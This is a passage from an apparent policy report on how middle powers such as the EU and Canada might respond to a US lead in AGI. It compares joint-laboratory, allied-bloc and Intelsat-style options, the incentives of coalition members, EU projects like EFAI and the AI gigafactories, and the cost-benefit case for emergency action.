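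*CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), therefore describes a laboratory that would be open where it responsibly could be and secret where necessary, with several levels of security. Private companies could build on its basic research and contribute money after screening. Like-minded countries outside the EU could join as partners, and the participating governments and companies would share the benefits.

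CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, roughly a tenth of what Leicht's plan would cost per year. The EU, member countries and selected companies would provide most of the money, and the laboratory would earn some by licensing technology and renting out compute. A legal analysis that CFG commissioned recommends a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU body that can pool public and private money under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty. The EU already uses this form for its shared supercomputers, so governments would not need to negotiate a new treaty. That could save years, but the project would be an EU institution, in which Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could only be partners.

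A laboratory of this kind makes most sense for research on new methods, where a good idea matters more than the number of chips. It is a poor way to run a business, because a council of governments would struggle to decide which customers to pursue or which products to drop. CFG approves of a plan to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over", so that the effort would start like CERN and later become more like Airbus.

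### A bloc led by the United States

Allies could also rely on American developers and help them stay ahead of China. Anthropic's paper *2028*, published on 14 May, uses two scenarios to describe how this might go.

In the good scenario, the US government closes the gaps in its controls and secures the one-to-two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for, so China cannot match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI. The lead attracts allies, which buy American systems and help set international rules, and the larger market strengthens the lead.

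In the bad scenario, Washington relaxes its controls or leaves the gaps in them open. Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and Chinese firms adopt them faster than American firms adopt theirs. China also sells cheap AI abroad, especially to poorer countries, using data centres with older chips. It can spare those chips because its own developers use American ones bought, smuggled or rented abroad. The technology is slightly worse, but it spreads widely enough to give China influence over the countries that use it.

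Anthropic thinks having the best model matters most in the competition, but that adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability during the transition matter too. It cites a study estimating that tighter chip controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a gap in the controls, the use of controlled chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

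This bloc's developers are already at the frontier, so it doesn't have to spend $500 billion on catching up. The United States and its main allies also have the slim majority of world output that Davidson's argument requires.

The benefits allies would get in return are much less clear. Anthropic credits companies such as ASML, TSMC and Samsung with much of the West's lead in chips, but in its scenarios allied governments have no vote and no guaranteed access. The US imposed its June export controls four weeks later. A bloc that keeps China two years behind could leave its members exposed to such controls, with fewer alternatives than they have now. Anthropic would also profit from selling to allied countries, so it has an interest in presenting their dependence as an alliance.

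Allies could make the bloc safer for themselves by asking for enforceable rights, such as access to new models at the same time as American firms, in return for enforcing export controls. They are most likely to get these rights while American chips still depend on Dutch machines and Korean memory.

### A body that includes the leaders

Intelsat shows that a technological leader sometimes agrees to share control. In 1964, the United States and other, mostly Western, countries set up a joint system of communications satellites. The first satellite was in orbit within eight months, and by July 1969 the system covered the whole world. Each country invested in proportion to its expected use, and its votes depended on its investment.

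The members got satellites within months, but it took nine years for them to get a fairer share of power. Comsat, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and at first owned about 61% of it. Other members disliked this, and after years of negotiation a permanent agreement took effect in 1973 that limited any single member to 40% of the votes.

Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model for developing AGI. Middle powers would get access to the best system without having to build a rival, and could gain influence over time because their shares would grow with use. The United States needed foreign partners for Intelsat in 1964 because an international telephone call requires a ground station at each end, so a satellite system without foreign members would have been nearly useless. It does not need partners in the same way now, since an American AI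 company can earn plenty at home. A coalition would therefore have to bargain using the supplies that the company still needs from abroad.

Intelsat also shows how a leader can use other members' dependence to protect its position. In the early 1970s, France and Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. Washington agreed only on condition that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later captured a large part of the launch market. This gave them independence only because a rocket was still worth having six or seven years later.

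The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system. If China did the same, an Intelsat for AI would amount to an American-led bloc in which the allies had votes. That would still be much better for them than Anthropic's version.

The leading countries could instead agree to limit how fast they develop AI, which would stop a lead from growing without requiring anyone to share a model. The United States and China would have to join, and eventually so would any other country able to build a frontier model. The agreement would cost little compared with a data centre. Middle powers could supply inspectors, or sell chipmaking equipment only to countries that accept the limits.

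The precedent is discouraging. In 1946, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb and offered, in the Baruch Plan, to hand nuclear technology to an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections were in place everywhere, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An American government with a large lead in AI might make a similar offer, and China would have the same reason to refuse it. Agreement should be easier while the two countries are close in AI capability.

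### Why countries might not pay

Suppose ten countries of equal size can build a $500 billion model for $50 billion each, and the finished model is worth $80 billion to each of them, so each gains $30 billion. If the coalition publishes the model, or sells it to everyone on equal terms, a country that stays out gets the same $80 billion benefit without helping to pay for development. The other nine would still gain about $24 billion each if they went ahead alone, so every country would like to be the one that stays out, and if several try, the project may not happen.

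A coalition can reduce this free riding by reserving benefits for members. This is easier with AI than with particle physics, because the developer can give members' firms priority when computing time is scarce. But a closed model does less to protect poorer countries from monopoly prices, or to reduce the value of winning for the two leaders in a race.

The coalition can also agree that nobody pays until enough countries have signed. If the project needs all ten, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of $80 billion, so it does better by signing. But the last country to sign could then demand special terms, since its refusal would stop the project. CERN's convention avoided this by taking effect once seven countries had ratified it, as long as they included Switzerland, the host, and provided at least 75% of the budget.

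The EU applies a similar principle to its planned AI "gigafactories", very large data centres with public funding. Member states had to commit before the call for bids opened, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's supercomputers. Bidders could then see which governments would contribute.

### How a leader could buy off a member

The greater danger comes after the project starts. Suppose each country has paid half of its $50 billion when the leader offers one of them an incentive to leave. The project has a 75% chance of success, so the country's stake is worth about $60 billion. The table shows how much the leader would have to offer, in money or in favours of equal value.

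| Rule on leaving | 75% chance of success | 25% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The country keeps its stake | Nothing | Nothing |
| It forfeits its stake | $35 billion | Nothing |
| It forfeits its stake and has paid everything in advance | $60 billion | $20 billion |

If a departing member can keep its stake, it saves $25 billion by leaving and loses nothing, as long as the others finish the work. Making it forfeit the stake discourages leaving while the project is going well, but not when the project is in trouble and the stake is worth only $20 billion, less than the country still owes. Advance payment helps most then, because leaving would no longer save the country any money. A coalition should therefore require both forfeiture and advance payment, and hold the money where no single member can take it back.

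Britain's departure from Airbus fits this pattern, and it shows that a project can survive the loss of a government if it keeps the firms and people it needs. Britain withdrew in 1969, before the first aircraft had flown, when the project looked expensive and had no firm orders. Rolls-Royce, which was to supply the engines, had won a huge order from the American manufacturer Lockheed. But the British company that designed the wings stayed on as a private contractor, partly with German money, and Britain rejoined ten years later by buying a 20% share.

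An AI coalition might not survive the loss of the Netherlands. Without the Dutch company ASML, the coalition could not credibly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, so the leader would need to win over only one country. The leader would probably use tariffs, intelligence or military protection, which can easily be worth more than $60 billion to a country that feels unsafe. To keep the Netherlands in, the other members could give it a larger stake and promise to compensate it for American retaliation. No penalty clause can fully prevent a departure, since a sovereign state can always break a contract and accept the consequences.

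### Sites, votes and leaks

Governments want jobs and data centres at home. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest gigafactories, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026). The EU's call for bids allows three large sites, though countries can bid together. The Good Lobby reports that Vienna, Prague and the small Spanish town of Móra la Nova have lobbied to be hosts.

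CERN had the same trouble in the 1960s, when member states proposed rival sites for its next accelerator. They argued for years before deciding to build it next to the existing laboratory. Airbus did divide its work among countries, which kept governments loyal but sometimes caused expensive mistakes. In 2006, engineers found that wiring for the A380 did not fit, partly because the German and French factories had used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft reached customers about two years late.

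CFG would put all the researchers in one place and allow one to five sites for compute. This is a sensible compromise, because a research team split among six capitals would lose much of its speed, whereas researchers can use chips that are far away. Several countries could therefore host a data centre, which would give their governments something to show voters.

**Voting.** If each member independently supports 95% of proposals, a coalition that requires unanimity will approve about 60% of them with ten members and only 25% with 27. With simple majority voting, it would approve nearly all of them. Weighting votes by investment, as Intelsat did, would speed up decisions further but give small countries less reason to join. The Airbus partners kept separate accounts and negotiated over who did what until 2001, when they merged the business into a single company.

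Governments could limit themselves to appointing the managers, setting the budget for several years and deciding who may use the model. If they also had to approve each training run, a two-month delay would set the coalition back by as much progress as the leaders used to make in four months, assuming the leaders now move twice as fast.

**Leaks.** More sites also mean more places to steal from. If each site has a 5% chance each year of a serious breach, a project with two sites has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a project with six has about a 26% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but the added risk from each site is a reason to choose the smallest version of CFG's design. Governments could spread the less sensitive work, such as adapting models for hospitals, across more sites and keep the newest model in one or two places.

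### The European Future AI Initiative

The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office.

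EFAI will start with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI already has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

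The laboratory will be open and non-profit, and it will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026). So it aims at the frontier by looking for a different technical approach, not by matching the leaders' spending. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that plans for a similarly named project, the European Frontier AI Initiative, also included AI agents and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Those are closer to what the leading laboratories already do.

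Le Fil IA also reports that EFAI will get 100 million chip-hours a year. The site publishes AI-written summaries without human review, so the figure should be treated with caution. The reported amount equals about 11,400 chips running constantly. Leicht's plan calls for about 3 million chips, roughly 260 times as many.

That is still enough for serious research. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. EFAI would have enough compute for about 35 runs of that size a year, though experiments would take some of it. It could test new ideas on models large enough to show whether they work, but it would need far more chips to turn a successful idea into a frontier model. An open laboratory would probably have published the idea before it got those chips.

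Only two members of EFAI, the Netherlands and Germany, control a major chokepoint. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada are not members. CFG argued that Canadian, Swiss and British partners would bring talent, money and infrastructure to such a project. Japanese and Korean members would add more bargaining power.

### Other projects

One of the EU's smaller projects for training models is OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium that builds open language models. It includes about a dozen universities and companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha, and plans to cover 35 languages, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. In December 2025 it received more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. It aims to give European companies and public bodies models they can inspect and adapt, rather than to overtake OpenAI.

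The winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), and applications closed in April. One year is short for a frontier project, because a model trained in that time would soon need a successor. Germany also has its own programme, Next Frontier AI, and a technology alliance with Canada.

The gigafactories are by far the largest European effort. The Commission is offering €10 billion of public money for seven sites and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen countries have signed a joint procurement agreement, that bidding closed on 12 November, and that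 the winners should be known in early 2027.

| Project | Chips running constantly | Compared with Leicht's 3 million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM, if it used its hours in one year | About 1,100 | 0.04% | Open models in European languages |
| EFAI | About 11,400 | 0.4% | Research on new kinds of AI |
| One gigafactory | At least 100,000 | 3% | Compute for companies and researchers |
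| All seven gigafactories | At least 700,000 | 23% | Compute for companies and researchers |

As planned, the gigafactories would give Europe almost a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan. But they will serve many users in several countries, and no organisation is responsible for training a frontier model on them. The €30 billion budget also looks too small. At Leicht's prices, which include the buildings, it would pay for about 350,000 chips, half of what the seven sites need. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the budget was committed when bidding opened, and that the chips will be American.

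The gigafactories will also take time to build. Construction should start in 2027, but a German site that took the 42 months Carnegie considers typical would not run its first chips until mid-2030. Meanwhile, private companies are going ahead with their own projects, including Stargate Norway, a commercial data centre in Narvik that will have about as many chips as one gigafactory.

Canada is cooperating with the EU in a more limited way. Its researchers and start-ups can now use Jupiter, a German supercomputer, and the other machines that the EU helps to fund, according to Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Canada and the EU together still have far less compute than the giant American data centres. The arrangement helps researchers but does not create a shared developer or a common bargaining position.

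Companies have also made plans. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that on 2 December, eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised to speed up AI development through joint projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced the initiative, and that Macron said Europe could win the race. The initiative seems better suited to spreading AI through industry than to building a frontier model, since its members include an aircraft maker and a car maker.

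In September, a group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe should have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is three times the EU's share in the Oxford blueprint. To reach that share, Europe would need 48 times as much compute as it has today if the world's total doubled every year for four years. The seven gigafactories would slightly more than double the capacity of the EU's existing network of public AI data centres.

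## Whether to treat it as an emergency

A government that declares an emergency commits large sums quickly, skips some of its usual checks and neglects other priorities. To justify doing this over AGI, it has to believe that another country's lead would do great harm, that little time remains to prevent it, and that ordinary policy would be too slow. Population ageing, for example, will cost rich countries a great deal, but it happens slowly enough for them to handle it through ordinary budgets. The emergency measures also need a fair chance of working, because if they fail, the country will have spent the money and still have the problem.

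### How large the harm could be

*how can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of world output. Reed introduces the interview with Leicht by suggesting that such a country might demand another country's land or a military base.

That outcome requires both explosive growth and a leader that keeps its technology at home. Most economists do not expect explosive growth, and the leader's own companies would lose a lot of business if they couldn't sell abroad. A more moderate estimate of the loss is 10% of GDP a year, which is what a country lost to a monopolist in the earlier example about wages. The loss was only 2% with three competing developers. Three developers are competing now, so 2% is closer to present conditions, but all three are subject to the same government. Very large harm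 is plausible, but several things would have to go wrong together.

### How little time there is

The AI Futures Project now forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that is right, governments have about a year before the leader's research could speed up sharply. But in December 2025 the same group had delayed its forecast dates by three to five years. A government that followed these forecasts closely would have slowed its preparations last winter and then had to rush them this autumn.

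Economic statistics show little sign of a runaway leader. In its 4 December outlook, the OECD expects 2026 growth of 2.5% in the United States and 1% in the euro area, with the gap narrowing over the next two years, according to CFi.CN's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026). At this year's rates, American output would take more than six years to gain 10% on the euro area's. South Korea, which has no frontier developer, could grow by 3.8% because it sells the chips that AI companies need. The whole EU grew by 1.5% in the year to the third quarter, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts American productivity growth over the same period at 2.1%, about its average since the 1940s.

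AI is also only one cause of the differences that do exist. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that 32 economies now produce 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF attributes the uneven growth to demand for AI and to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which has hurt countries that import energy. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment. This demand indicates where companies are investing, but not whether the investment has paid off.

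AI has not yet changed how most people work. The OECD found that fewer than 10% of individuals use it at work every day, and that most firms that use AI have not reorganised around it, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively.

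These figures are good evidence that economic divergence hasn't begun, but much weaker evidence that it won't. On the hyperbolic path described earlier, a leader six months ahead would be only 10% larger than its follower five years before growth exploded, so a government that waited for proof in GDP figures would probably respond too late.

### Whether ordinary policy is too slow

In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it in 2026. The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, and the current one runs through 2027.

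Negele and colleagues add that EU spending and tax measures still need unanimous agreement, so any member can block them. In 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote an influential report on European competitiveness. A year later, the EU had fully carried out 43 of the report's 383 recommendations, about 11%.

Ordinary procedures are almost certainly too slow for building a frontier model, since a German data centre approved today would probably not run its first chips until 2030. But they are fast enough for some of the cheaper strategies. A government can sign an access agreement, hire a few dozen experts or download an open-weight model within months. The case for emergency powers is therefore much stronger for construction permits and large budgets than for AI policy in general.

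### What waiting could cost

**The lead may get harder to stop.** In Sytsma's simulations, strong restrictions prevented about twice as many runaway leads when they began early. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) gives two real examples of early investments that paid off: Taiwan's in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s.

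Other early bets failed. In 1982, Japan started its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. The United States, Britain and the European Community feared that Japan would dominate computing and launched large programmes of their own. Japan's project ended after ten years without producing the computers they had feared. Countries that act early can't know which leads will last. In about a fifth of Sytsma's runs, the lead faded without any intervention.

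**Catching up gets more expensive.** Leicht estimates that each six months of delay adds at least $100 billion to the cost of a frontier project. That is a reason to start soon only if the coalition would eventually build one. If it would do better to buy access, the rising cost is another reason not to build.

**Followers may lose their ways of learning.** Leicht warns that laboratories are separating their teams and that a follower cannot distil a model it is not allowed to use. So far, learning in these ways has become harder but is still possible, and open-weight models were only about four months behind when Epoch AI last measured the gap. Governments can also hire people with laboratory experience now, without agreeing to spend $500 billion.

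**Partner countries have already lost access once.** According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos less than two weeks before the June order cut them off. The best argument against treating this as an emergency is that the order was a domestic policy mistake, which the government withdrew within three weeks. Leicht also thinks Washington did not mean to hurt its allies, but finds this more worrying, because officials who don't think about allies won't be deterred by harming them.

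The June order is a good reason to prepare for interruptions but a weaker reason to build a frontier model, since a fallback model and some secure computing capacity would have been enough for three weeks. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) likewise argues that managing the risks of dependence is more effective than building every layer of AI technology from scratch.

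### What a crash programme could make worse

Other countries eventually caught up with Britain in manufacturing and with America in semiconductors, which is a reason not to panic about a lead in AGI. But overtaking Britain took about a century, too long to help a government that has to pay pensions next year. AI developers have copied one another much faster, which is a better reason to expect a lead to fade, as long as the leader keeps selling its models.

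The money could also do more good elsewhere. In their RUSI commentary, McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern argue that middle powers cannot realistically build the latest model and do not need to. They want Britain and Canada to use AI in areas such as farming and shipbuilding instead. In a $25 trillion economy, even the OECD's lower estimate of 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year would add about $500 billion to annual output after ten years. But a country that spent everything on adopting foreign models could lose much of that benefit if it lost access to them. A coalition could afford both to build its own model and to spread the use of AI, but the two programmes would compete for the same officials, engineers and power stations.

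A sense of emergency can also lead to bad deals. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks forecasts that Europe will be finished within five years unless it has frontier models. She objects that these forecasts lead to demands for permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for American cloud companies. Her objection does not show that the forecasts are wrong, but a government that believes it has no time is in a poor position to bargain.

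**Provoking the leader.** The leading country might respond to a foreign crash programme with emergency measures of its own. In January 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, recommended several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project and promised American "dominance for the next century". It also called for the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turned into weapons against the United States. A foreign crash programme would give supporters of such plans a new argument, and could make both sides less willing to slow down for safety.

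Leicht hopes that American officials would ignore the coalition's project because they expected it to fail, but they might stop ignoring it just as it began to succeed. The coalition could also promise to share its model, which would make coming second less harmful for everyone. American officials would have no easy way to check that promise, though.

Treating AGI as an emergency could leave power unchecked. The same memo proposed a steering committee reporting directly to the president, and a computing cluster on a military base under a general. It modelled this on the committee that organised American weapons research in 1940 and on Operation Warp Speed, which produced Covid vaccines within a year. Both succeeded, and a project that needs a parliamentary vote for every decision will not reach the frontier.

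But emergency powers can last much longer than the reason for them. In 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran, and presidents were still renewing it 46 years later. AGI makes this more dangerous, because a leader with obedient AI would need fewer officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Any emergency law should expire after a fixed period, such as a year, unless parliament votes to renew it. The people who run the programme should not decide whether the emergency continues.

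### Preparing now and committing later

Between doing nothing and spending $500 billion, a government can pay for the slow preparatory work and postpone the large commitment. The most developed version is the plan that RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published in December 2025. Its executive summary warns that both premature investment and a failure to secure access could be very costly (Negele and colleagues). It therefore proposes an "AGI Preparedness Report" with five features:

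- The president of the European Commission would commission it, to examine how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its societies for rapid change and strengthen international stability.
- The lead author would have technical credibility and high political standing, as well as independence and a small expert team.
- The analysis would be rigorous, look ahead and be open about uncertainty.
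- The team would deliver it quickly, ideally within six months.
- The European Council, where national leaders meet, would receive it at a dedicated event, so that diplomacy could begin at the same time.

Negele and colleagues defend asking for a report against the objection that it is a way to avoid a decision. They argue that Europe may get only a few chances to act, and that hundreds of billions spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changed. AGI would also affect defence, taxation and employment at once, so separate ministries could easily adopt conflicting policies. Technical details can also change which policy makes sense.

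They also argue that preparing for early AGI builds capacity that stays useful if progress slows, while preparing for late AGI leaves Europe exposed if it comes early. Expertise, power lines and legal agreements do stay useful, but chips less so, because they soon need replacing.

The plan's main weakness is how long it would take. If the Commission had ordered the report when the plan came out, the report would have arrived around the time of the June export controls. A report started now would arrive in mid-2027, which may be the year research is automated, and governments would then have to act on it faster than they acted on Draghi's report.

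Governments can take some measures without waiting for a report. Winter-Levy and colleagues find that control of a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. Chatham House recommends formal access agreements, enough domestic expertise to evaluate foreign systems, and a way out if circumstances change. Governments could also choose data centre sites, obtain permits and grid connections, and draft the coalition's founding agreement before they decide whether to build.

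Such preparation is worth a lot because it reduces the cost of waiting. Suppose a coalition will learn in six months whether it needs its own frontier model, and waiting until then would raise the price from $500 billion to $600 billion. If it starts now, it will have spent $60 billion by the time it learns the answer, and can cancel if it doesn't need the model. Starting now is cheaper on average only if the probability of needing the model is above 38%. But if $1 billion of planning halved the extra cost of a late start, the planning would pay for itself at a probability of only 2%. These figures leave out the greater risk that a late project fails, which favours starting earlier. They also assume that governments would cancel a project after spending $60 billion, which is optimistic.

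### When a $500 billion project would be worth it

Suppose the frontier project costs $500 billion and has a 30% chance of averting the harm. It is worth the money if

p × 0.3 × H > $500 billion

where *p* is the probability that the harm would otherwise happen and *H* is its total cost. So *p* × *H* has to exceed about $1.7 trillion.

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and together they produce roughly $25 trillion a year. Losing 10% of that would cost them $2.5 trillion a year. If the loss were permanent, its present value would be about $83 trillion at a 3% discount rate, and the project would be worth its cost if the chance of the loss were just 2%. If the loss lasted five years, it would total $12.5 trillion, and the chance would have to be about 13%, or 15% with the same discounting.

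The table gives the necessary probability for other cases, all discounted at 3%.

| How long the loss lasts | 10% of output | 2% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | Never worth it |
| 5 years | 15% | 73% |
| 10 years | 8% | 39% |
| 20 years | 4% | 22% |
| Permanently | 2% | 10% |

Whether to treat a lead as an emergency depends mostly on how long it lasts, which is what researchers know least about. In one of Sytsma's examples of a fading lead, the gaps halve every 27 years. If a 10% loss faded that slowly, the project would be worth it at a probability of about 4% or more. If the loss faded at the speed of copying in Gan's model, where a gap halves in six and a half months, the probability would have to be at least 87%.

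The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Failure when it matters most.** The harm would be greatest if the leader's research sped up dramatically and Washington stopped selling chips, but the project would then be least likely to succeed. If its chance of success in that situation were 5% instead of 30%, the necessary probability would rise from 2% to 12% for a permanent loss.
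- **Staying at the frontier.** Suppose a successful project then needed $50 billion a year for new equipment, with no revenue to offset it. The expected cost would double to about $1 trillion, and so would the necessary probability for a permanent loss, to 4%.
- **Cheaper alternatives.** Suppose access agreements, reserve chips and a fallback model cost $50 billion and had a 20% chance of averting the same harm. The frontier project would then add only ten percentage points for another $450 billion. The extra money would be worth spending at a probability of about 5% if the loss were permanent, and 39% if it lasted five years.
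- **Side effects.** If the project made the race more reckless and so raised the chance of an equally costly disaster by one percentage point, the expected damage would be about $830 billion, more than the project itself costs.
- **Growth and other benefits.** If the coalition's economy grew by 2% a year, a permanent 10% loss would grow with it, and a probability of 0.7% would be enough. The project might also earn revenue, improve security or help members bargain for better access.

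Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of an unprecedented event from a 0.5% chance. People who expect a permanent lead can therefore justify the project with almost any probability they choose, which is a good reason to distrust their calculation. Comparing the project with cheaper alternatives is more useful, because governments can find out what those alternatives would cost and whether suppliers would agree to them.

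### Signs that would justify emergency action

Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest watching the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They consider fast progress combined with a large gap the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. Fast progress is less alarming if everybody can soon use the results, and a large gap matters less if it grows slowly.

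Negele and colleagues give examples of events that could trigger faster decisions: AI that works by itself on month-long tasks, widespread disruption of the labour market, or a credible demonstration that someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe. These suit a general AI emergency, but the signs below are more specific to economic dominance. The thresholds are rough judgements, and a government would have to adjust them as evidence came in.

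| Sign | Situation in late 2026 | Threshold for emergency action |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | About twice the old rate at Anthropic | Four times the old rate for six months, confirmed by outsiders |
| Lag of open-weight models | About four months | More than a year, or the best open developers stop publishing |
| Access for allies | Mostly restored after June | Allied firms wait more than six months for models that American firms already use |
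| Competition at the frontier | Three American developers close together | One pulls far ahead and keeps its best model for itself |
| Growth of the robot stock | Last doubling took six years | Doubling within about a year, mostly in one country |
| Economic growth | US about 1.5 points ahead of the euro area | A gap of five points for a year, with no other explanation |

No single sign is enough to justify declaring an emergency. The clearest reason to act would be faster research combined with either a growing lag or blocked access, because the leader would be gaining quickly while followers lost ways to catch up. The last two signs are more reliable evidence of economic dominance, but they would probably appear too late for a coalition that needs at least two years to build a frontier model. By then, the coalition would do better to use its emergency powers to protect essential services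 and to bargain using any supplies the leader still needed.

Governments also need a way to see the early signs. The estimate of AI progress at Anthropic exists only because the company let METR's staff in. If the leading laboratories stopped admitting outsiders and kept their best models internal, governments could no longer see the first sign. Middle powers should ask for regular independent measurement in their access agreements and treat a sudden refusal as a warning.
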